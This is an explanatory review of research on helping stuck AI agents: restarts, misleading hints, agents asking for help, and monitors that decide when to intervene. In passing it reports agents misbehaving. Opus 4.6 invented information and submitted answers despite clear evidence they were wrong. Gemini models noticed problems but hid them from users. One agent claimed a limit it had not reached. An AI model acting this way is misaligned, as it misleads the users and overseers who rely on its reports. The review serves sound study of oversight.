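Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10–20% on Python tasks. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some lookup methods, consolidating the conversation closed the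 gap completely. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and they reduced it by rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions.

These experiments used conversations, and the evidence on agents is less clear. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, studied repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. If the attempts had been independent, agents would have solved 98.6% of the problems within three tries, but they solved 81.2%. Yang attributes the shortfall to agents seeing their failed attempts, which makes them about seven times as likely to make an error at each step. Some of the shortfall may instead arise because the problems agents fail on the first try tend to be harder.

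Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested restarts on the same benchmark in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. When a monitor predicted that a run would fail, they stopped it and started the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, without the old conversation. This barely changed the share of problems solved, from 66.6% to 66.8%. The share rose to 71.8% when the new run could also inspect the old run's code changes. These came with a warning that they were unverified, and they had no effect unless the agent applied them. The researchers chose code over a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries made the new run stick to the old reasoning.

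Agents can perform much worse when they start from flawed work that they have no reason to doubt. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five recent agents, including GPT-6-Sol, from work that another agent had wrongly declared finished, without telling them that the earlier attempt had failed. On one set of software tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from clean code. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start, even though the agents could pass most of those tests from a clean start.

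A restart message should be short. It can state the task, the facts the agent has confirmed, what failed, and the new hint, and it can mark any leftover work as unverified. It should leave out the reasoning that led to the failure. This advice combines findings from several experiments, none of which tested all of these recommendations together.

A restart can't help an agent that lacks the ability or the idea it needs. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), clearing the context changed how coding agents failed but didn't make them succeed more often. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that continuing usually beat restarting, so a restart makes the most sense when an agent keeps returning to a failed approach.

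### Confident and wrong

Agents can also be too willing to take advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, a model that could see the solution wrote a plausible but wrong idea in the user's voice, beginning with "I think". For customer service tasks, fixed rules supplied the suggestions, such as that upgrading to business class would solve the user's problems. The tasks didn't change, so an agent could ignore the suggestion and still succeed.

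The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model lost.

| Model | Customer service | Software problems | Command-line tasks | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | 10.9% | 46.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.2% | 9.2% | 34.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 10.5% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.2% | 16.1% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.7% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 15.9% |

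Stronger models aren't reliably better at resisting bad suggestions. Opus 4.8's score fell the least on command-line tasks, but the comparison is uneven because each Gemini model faced suggestions it had written itself, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the ones for Opus. On the software problems, where the same model wrote the suggestions for everyone, Opus had the highest original score but lost a larger share of it than any Gemini model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also found that every model did worse after a wrong suggestion, and that resistance was only weakly related to reasoning ability.

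Newer models may be better at defending an answer they already have. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers either together or one at a time. Presenting them one at a time lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o. But when GPT-5.2 had first declined to answer and had to defend that choice, its rate of declining fell by 29.5 points. A stuck agent often has no answer to defend, so it may be especially open to a wrong one.

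Wu and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents that went along with bad advice most often accepted it as fact without examining it. In customer service, the agents usually noticed the problem, but in 23–34% of those cases the Gemini models never told the user. An adviser therefore can't assume that an agent agrees just because it doesn't object.

Models are more likely to follow bad advice when it is attributed to an expert. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on questions they had already answered correctly. They switched to a particular wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and 12.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a majority.

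### When the agent knows more than the adviser

A wrong hint can hurt an agent that already has all the information it needs. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models had to reach a target on a map. Two of them, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini, reached fewer targets when given a complete map and misleading directions than when given the map alone.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent is already right. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, then suggested the correct option after a wrong answer and a wrong option after a correct one.

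| Model | Wrong answers fixed by a correct suggestion | Right answers lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% |

These models are old, but their results show what an adviser is trading off. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is already right about the point a hint addresses, and *q* the chance that the hint is right. *U* is the share of wrong answers that a correct hint fixes, and *F* is the share of right answers that a wrong hint overturns. If *p* and *q* are independent, then

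expected change in accuracy = *q*(1 − *p*)*U* − (1 − *q*)*pF*

An adviser's rough guess can help a weak agent but harm a strong one. With Claude Sonnet 4's figures, if the agent is right half the time, a hint helps on average as long as it is right more than 19% of the time. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the hint has to be right more than 68% of the time.

A bad hint can still harm a stuck agent, even one that will probably fail anyway, because *p* refers to the particular point the hint addresses. An agent that can't fix a bug may have found the right file, and a confident hint about a different file could lead it away from the right one.

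Even a bare "that's wrong" can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Reporting a failure without guessing at the cause is safer only if the adviser is sure there was a failure.

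### Giving the agent something to check

An agent that can test a hint can find out if the hint is wrong. Wu and colleagues instructed two Gemini models to follow misleading suggestions exactly on software problems. The models still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the problems, because they could run tests and correct themselves.

Warnings are less dependable. A general warning about misguided requests cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on command-line tasks from 46.7% to 18.3%, but made almost no difference on software problems. Telling the model exactly which suggestion to ignore removed most of the loss on both, and on the academic questions it raised scores 11–14% above their original level. Ruling out a tempting wrong idea can apparently be a useful hint, at least when the adviser knows the idea is wrong.

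Supplying the evidence itself also helps. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined a model's damaging errors in games and found that it had often misread evidence in its own tool results. A note stating the fact it had missed made its next step more likely to match that of a successful run, while five sentences of advice to check its work did not. Better single steps didn't lead to better games, though. Over 975 games, a package that included such notes raised the average score only from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error.

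The Minecraft agent could check a hint such as "Dig down three blocks and see whether you reach stone," because it would find out after three blocks if the adviser was wrong.

An adviser who knows the exact correction can also write it directly into the agent's work. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared sending a model a message about an error with editing the answer itself, which meant correcting the error, deleting whatever depended on it, and letting the model continue from there. On GPQA, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went from 10% accuracy to 46% after nine rounds of messages and 69% after nine rounds of edits, even though another model made the edits, often badly.

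Choi and colleagues also asked 15 people who had written academic papers to correct a model's summaries of papers they knew. The participants found editing the summaries less tiring than sending the model messages, partly because they didn't have to reread a whole new draft each time. They rated a mixture of the two highest, since editing does little for someone who can see that a passage is wrong but doesn't know how to fix it. Most commercial providers don't let users edit an answer and have the model continue from the edit, so for now this method mainly suits models that people run themselves.

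## When the agent asks for help

A supervisor who has to watch for trouble spends time on agents that are doing well. If agents ask when they need help, the supervisor can do other work until a question arrives. For this to work, an agent has to notice that it is stuck, decide that the problem is worth someone's time, write a question, turn the answer into a plan and resume work.

### How the Minecraft agent asks

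Wang and colleagues built all of these steps into AHCE (Active Human-Augmented Challenge Engagement), their system for the Minecraft agent. A language model acts as planner and splits a goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, into sub-tasks. A second model, which sees only the game's image, carries them out. If the planner's revisions fail too many times in a row, a third model takes over and questions the expert.

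Wang and colleagues trained this questioning model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the good ones among a model's many attempts. The model practiced on questions whose answers combine several facts, none of them about Minecraft, and learned to pause its reasoning and request outside information. In the game, these requests go to a person. The model can follow up if the reply is vague. It then writes a complete plan, which the system adds to the planner's instructions. If the advice is to get out of a desert, the system can also insert a ready-made movement, such as walking forward for ten seconds.

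Ten people with Minecraft experience each helped the agent through 15 tasks. For comparison, the researchers tried a simpler version that showed the expert the agent's raw log instead of asking questions.

| Help | Medium tasks completed | Expert's time | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0 s | 10% | 0 s |
| Expert reads the raw log | 86% | 81 s | 68% | 310 s |
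| Smaller questioning model (7B) | 94% | 57 s | 78% | 122 s |
| Larger questioning model (32B) | 96% | 33 s | 82% | 79 s |

Most of the gain on hard tasks came from having an expert at all. The agent without help could keep correcting itself, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. Compared with the raw log, questions from the larger model added 14 percentage points and cut the expert's time by about three-quarters.

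The extra 14 points are less certain than the rest. If the 15 tasks were split evenly between easy, medium and hard, each percentage comes from 50 runs, and 14 points is only seven runs. The questioning model also writes the new plan, and nobody tested it without an expert, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its questions and how much from its planning. The planner was Qwen-plus, a weak model by current standards, and the researchers had removed the agent's memory of earlier successes. A current model might dig for stone without asking an expert.

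### How many failures to allow

Wang and colleagues chose AHCE's limit of three failures in a row by trying different limits on two tasks. The agent always made a wooden sword with any limit up to five. On the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%, but the agent's success fell sharply with limits above three. Both tasks are also part of the main test, so the limit may suit that test better than it would suit new tasks.

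The agent still needed the expert at every limit. On the pickaxe task, the expert's time levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the time a person needs to diagnose and correct a gap that the agent can't fill alone. This minimum restricts how many agents one person can help, but it was measured on a single task and would probably change with the expert, the display and the missing knowledge.

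Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, explain mathematically why it makes sense to count failures. Suppose an agent that handles a purchase needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be in the company's records. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain it, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

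*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

If *p* and α are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the chance falls to 17%, 10% and 6%, because each failure is further evidence that the answer isn't there. Eventually the likely gain no longer justifies another search. The Minecraft agent's failures can similarly be read as evidence that it won't solve the problem alone.

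The best moment to ask also depends on what else the agent could do. In this model, an agent with other work may be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. It can also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system knows *p* and α, which a real supervisor would have to estimate.

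### Gaps that agents fill with guesses

An agent that is missing an instruction can guess and carry on, which leaves no failures to count. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help instead. They planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each of 300 software and database tasks. Some blockers are missing facts, as when a task asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others are ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory instructions.

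The agent can't look up the answers or reliably guess them, but it can question a simulated human, a language model that supplies the missing information when a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Agents discover most blockers only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that asked questions only at the start would miss most of what it needs to know.

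Trinh and colleagues score the questions in three ways:

- Blocker recall is the number of blockers the agent resolves by asking, divided by the number of blockers.
- Question precision is the number of relevant questions divided by the number of questions.
- Ask-F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here is how three imaginary agents would score on a task with four blockers.

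| Agent | Questions asked | Relevant questions | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about everything | 40 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| Chooses its questions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 67% |

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. An ordinary average would give the agent that asks about everything 55%. A high Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee a finished task. The agent that chooses its questions would still fail because one blocker remains, while the agent that asks about everything has all the information it needs. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three attempts.

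| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |

The first four models solved at least three-quarters of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, so they mostly failed because they lacked information they could have asked for. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one or two questions per task. Opus 4.6 asked more than four, but sometimes didn't ask even when it detected a problem. A model that classified the failures found 20 database runs in which Opus had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In eight of these, Opus submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, instead of asking for help.

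Newer agents do much better. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page showed Muse Wonder solving 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% in this ranking, well above its 24% in the original results, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the ranking, though, the best score is twice that of Opus 4.6. The scores don't show whether newer agents choose their questions better or just ask more.

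An agent's willingness to ask also depends on its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools and instructions. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), tested harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on some of the same tasks. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code. With its default instructions, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks. When the researchers told it that it must ask or fail, it asked nearly ten times as many questions and solved 53%. With tuned instructions, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded better when the researchers forbade it to infer missing requirements from the existing code.

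HiL-Bench covers only blocks caused by missing information. An agent that lacks a strategy or is fixated on a failed one may not know what to ask for.

### Asking about the right thing

A question wastes the supervisor's time if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had agents plan routes, schedules and staffing for an operator who knew facts missing from the records. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though the others sounded just as important. In one task with two vehicles, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered, only slightly more than the 32–41% they uncovered of the similar facts that didn't.

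Even a fact with a large effect may not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe is the same either way. Before asking, an agent could check whether any plausible answer would change its plan.

Agents also ask for information they already have. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the agents' 609 questions, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned one the user had left out. An answer can also mislead the agent. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed a task that it passed when it didn't ask.

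An agent that has settled for a poor result may ask permission to stop when it needs a new direction. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person and a coding agent tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Of the agent's 35 formal questions, 24 offered the option of accepting the current result or stopping. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question that either directed the agent to a different part of the system or challenged its claim that it had reached a limit. None came after a message that supplied missing information. This suggests that an agent's questions can be a poor guide to the help it needs, though this was a single project with no comparison run, and the agent might have found some of the improvements anyway.

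Real people also give less complete answers than simulated ones. In Tang and colleagues' study, when an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. HiL-Bench's simulated human gives the full answer to any well-aimed question, so the benchmark's results may overstate how well agents would do with real supervisors. An agent that can follow up on a vague answer, as AHCE can, has some protection against incomplete replies.

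### Training agents to ask

Before most agents used language models, researchers were already studying when agents should ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent playing CoinRun, a game where the goal is to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept going.

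The researchers then let the agent ask a mentor, another program trained with the coin in varying places, for its next move whenever it was uncertain. Asking for help always improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual scene. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because more of them came before the mistake. The agent's internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, which would explain why a misplaced coin didn't prompt it to ask.

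*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) set the theoretical goal that an agent's rate of asking for help should fall towards zero as it learns from its mentor.

For language models, HiL-Bench turned Ask-F1 into a training signal. Trinh and colleagues gave the model Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added the share of blockers it had discovered to the reward. On the question rewards alone, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. If a task has four blockers, finding a new one adds another 0.25 at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A developer whose experts are expensive could raise the penalty to make the model more selective about asking.

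After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also made it better at asking about software, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about when to ask. But the test used only 30 new tasks in each field, and the same kind of simulated human answered the questions.

Other methods train related skills. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) rewards agents for deciding well when to call an expert, then trains them on the expert's answers. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to hand important decisions back to the person. A simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with their method than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. All three methods used models in place of people for training or testing,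 so they show little about how real experts would react to the questions.

### How often deployed agents ask

In everyday use, coding agents seem to ask for help less often than their users correct them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns.

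Anthropic's February 2026 study found a much higher rate of questions on difficult work. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. The analysis covered 500,000 sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews.

The kind of work may explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues' figure covers turns of every difficulty, and half of those turns lasted about 20 seconds or less. The developers they studied were also early adopters, who may not be typical. Baumann and colleagues found the gap surprising.

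Many of these pauses had little to do with being stuck. According to Anthropic's breakdown in Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information (21%), and only 13% of the time to clarify a vague request. When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context and 17% because the agent seemed stuck or slow.

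## When an observer decides to step in

An observer is a person or program that reads an agent's trajectory as it grows and can send a hint the agent didn't request. The observer has to decide whether to intervene, at which step, and with what kind of help. With the Minecraft agent on the grass, this means judging whether it will find a cave by itself, how long to let it walk, and whether to ask it a question or tell it to dig.

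### How often agents recover unaided

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody steps in. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 trajectories of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. In one case, an agent looking up a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later and had reopened the airline's site after another three steps.

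The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents typically noticed an error within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more. If an observer waits two or three steps after an error, the agent will have recovered on its own in roughly a quarter of all cases.

Recovery also depended on the model. On desktop tasks, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of their errors, compared with 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, an agent running GPT-5 fixed 32.8% of its errors. This doesn't show that web errors are harder to fix, because the agent was different and the lack of screenshots in its records may have hidden some recoveries.

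After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have reused what they had just learned, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time.

Agents did no better when they fixed only some of their errors than when they fixed none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. An agent that has just corrected one mistake may therefore still need help with the next.

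Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor, ReCoF, to judge from the task and the last five steps whether an agent would fix a given error. Across the three desktop models, it caught 59–75% of the errors that persisted. A language model asked the same question directly caught 44–57%. Of the errors ReCoF predicted would persist, about three in ten went away without help. A real observer would have a harder job, because the researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error. They also sent no hints, so the study doesn't show whether stepping in would have helped.

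### How a helpful hint can lower overall success

False alarms would matter little if an unnecessary hint did nothing, but it can derail an agent that was doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the trade-off with three quantities. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without help, *r* the share of those failures that a hint rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. If every run gets the hint, then

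change in success rate = *f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and would complete 80 of them alone. An observer has a hint that would make 30% of the failing runs succeed and 10% of the successful runs fail.

| Who gets the hint | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All 100 runs | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 78 |
| Half the failing runs and a tenth of the successful ones | 3 | 0.8 | 82.2 |

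The hint is three times as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a successful one, but sending it to every run lowers the success rate because successful runs outnumber failing ones four to one. Sending it to every run has no net effect when *f* = *d*/(*r* + *d*), which here is 25%. If half the runs were failing, the same hint would add 10 completed tasks. The last row shows that an observer who can only roughly tell failing runs from successful ones may still help.

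Vasudev and colleagues tested this trade-off with a small model that predicted failure. Given one moment from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. When it expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several searches, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 percentage points. More detailed warnings, written by the agent's own model, reduced the harm for a Qwen model but lowered MiniMax's success rate further, to 25%.

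All the damage on these questions came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. One intervention could make the agent drop a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily, which set off more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening during an agent's first two steps.

Stepping in worked better where the agent usually failed. In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, the Qwen model failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes. At those rates, stepping in helps overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and the expected gain for Qwen was about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points. A supervisor could run the same kind of pilot before turning on automatic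 hints, although the results may not carry over to another model or kind of task.

Better prediction of failure would bring only limited gains. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that on the search questions, stepping in only on runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8 points, while running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11. The second estimate assumes a perfect judge, but a second attempt at least leaves the first one intact.

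An observer can also waste help on a run that nobody can save. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks to the same moment and compared letting the agent continue, calling in an expert program, and giving up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, calling the expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. The risk score couldn't distinguish these cases because it predicts only whether the agent will fail if it continues.

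*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that a failure predictor for coding agents can look accurate just because it detects difficult problems or weak models. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. This applies the retry baseline to the alarm as well as to the hint.

Model advisers usually interrupt even the runs that are going well. Teo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when advising live, interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Telling advisers to step in only if truly necessary gave similar results.

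### Trying every step

To find out when help would have worked, researchers must also try it at moments when an observer would have stayed silent. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,864 trajectories in *From Uncertainty to Action*. Two agents, running the models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, operated simulated phone apps by writing code, did household chores in a text game, and shopped in a simulated online store. For every step except the last, the researchers replayed the trajectory to that step, gave the agent help, and let it finish. They repeated this with four methods, producing about 82,000 continuations.

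| Method | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own model's thoughts on its progress towards the goal, with an instruction to keep reflecting before each action |
| Critic feedback | A critique and a corrected next action, after a critic has checked the work in a copy of the environment |
| Stronger model's action | The next action, chosen by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the agent must carry out |
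| Notes on past failures | A diagnosis and suggested next actions, based on notes about how the agent failed at other tasks |

Reflection is closest to a Socratic prompt, and the stronger model's action is a bottom-out hint for a single step. Li and colleagues call all four "steering". They define the outcome of steering as the change in the final score:

Δ(*m*, *t*) = score after steering with method *m* at step *t* − score without steering

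Scores run from 0 to 1, so steering a fully successful run can only leave its score unchanged or lower it. On the app tasks, steering at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs with every method, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. These tasks count as either solved or not, so a drop of 0.32 means the worst method turned nearly a third of Qwen's successes into failures. Some of those runs might also have failed if the agent had run again from the same point without steering.

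Li and colleagues then asked whether an observer could use an agent's uncertainty to decide when to act. They calculated 14 signals at each step, most of them from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. A classifier that used all the signals from a complete run was moderately good at detecting failure. Given a failing run and a successful one, it picked out the failing run 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen.

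The signals that best detected failure were not the best at finding the step where help worked. The signals' rankings on these two abilities had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The most consistent guide to the useful step was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own step was right, even though this was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma. It was still a poor guide, since within a typical failed run its ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of the notes on past failures. Asking the agent how confident it was worked even less well, since Gemma's stated confidence was complete at 86% of its steps.

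An observer who waits for the agent to make a clear error may step in too late. In runs that help could rescue, the first error a judge identified usually came in the last third, but help was most useful in the middle. Steering also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. One explanation is that the agent commits to a bad course before it does anything visibly wrong.

Failures on command-line tasks seem to follow a similar pattern. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs in which half the agents had made their decisive error by step 7. Recovery became impossible at around step 12, but the first visible failure did not appear until around step 16. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained small models to check each action before it runs. The checker can allow the action, send it back with a suggested correction,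 or pause the agent and ask a person for missing information. This improved task completion by up to 14% on 50 coding tasks, each worth two percentage points.

Late help could fail because the agent has already done damage or because it has too little time left to use the help. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests separating these explanations by varying both when help arrives and how much of the agent's earlier work is kept.

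The four methods also worked best at different times. Their results were moderately correlated on which failed runs could be rescued (0.17 to 0.66), but only weakly on how the steps within a run ranked (0.02 to 0.19). A good moment for a critique may therefore be a poor one for a reflection, so an observer has to consider the kind of help available when choosing the moment.

### Learning where help pays off

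Li and colleagues used their table of outcomes to train a monitor called VoS, short for Value of Steering. Its value function predicts Δ, the change in the final score, from all 14 signals and the step number. VoS always sends notes on past failures, because choosing among the four methods at each step did not reliably improve on using the notes every time.

VoS can work after a run or during it. After a run, it finds the step with the highest predicted value. If that value reaches a threshold, it takes the agent back to that step and sends the help. During a run, it steps in as soon as the predicted value reaches the threshold.

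The threshold limits how many successful runs VoS disturbs. Suppose the limit is 10% and the training data contains 100 successful runs. The researchers record the highest predicted value in each run and set the threshold so that only about 10 of them reach it. They tried limits from 5% to 30% and kept the one that worked best in training. VoS may exceed the limit on new runs, since they may differ from the training runs.

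VoS improved on unaided agents in all 12 combinations of task type, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. On average, it beat the best of five earlier methods by 2.9 points. The 7.8-point average somewhat overstates the typical gain, because the two combinations in which Qwen did household chores account for nearly half of the total. The other ten averaged 4.9 points.

Some of the gain also came from rerunning part of the task. Li and colleagues measured this by returning the agent to the same step without a message. The table shows results for steering after a run.

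| Task and agent | Success without help | Success with VoS | Points gained beyond rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 5.2 |
| Apps, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 1.4 |
| Chores, Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 5.0 |
| Chores, Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 17.3 |

On the chores, rerunning explains about half of Gemma's gain and a third of Qwen's. On the apps, rerunning alone made things slightly worse, so the messages added more than the overall gain. When VoS stepped in during Qwen's app tasks instead of afterwards, its messages added nothing beyond a rerun.

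Restraint was important. Steering Qwen once in every run lowered its score on the app tasks by 9.9 points, though it helped with the chores. Removing VoS's limit on disturbing successful runs lowered its gain in nine of the 12 combinations. Additional interventions helped only modestly. When the researchers allowed up to five per run on Gemma's app tasks, a single intervention gave at least 70% of the best gain for every method that improved results at all. This is encouraging for a supervisor who has time for only one hint per agent.

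A monitor's training target seems to matter more than how well it predicts failure. Zhang and colleagues changed only that target, training their monitor on the results of calling the expert instead of on whether the agent would fail. The average loss from choosing the wrong action fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They then tested another monitor trained on the results of intervening, this time with GPT-5.4 available to take over the task. On 300 new chores, this monitor called GPT-5.4 in 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. With a monitor that relied on predicted failure, the figures were 48% and 37%. Handing every run to GPT-5.4 gave a 40% success rate. The agents ran small models, and the benefit nearly disappeared on two sets of reasoning questions.

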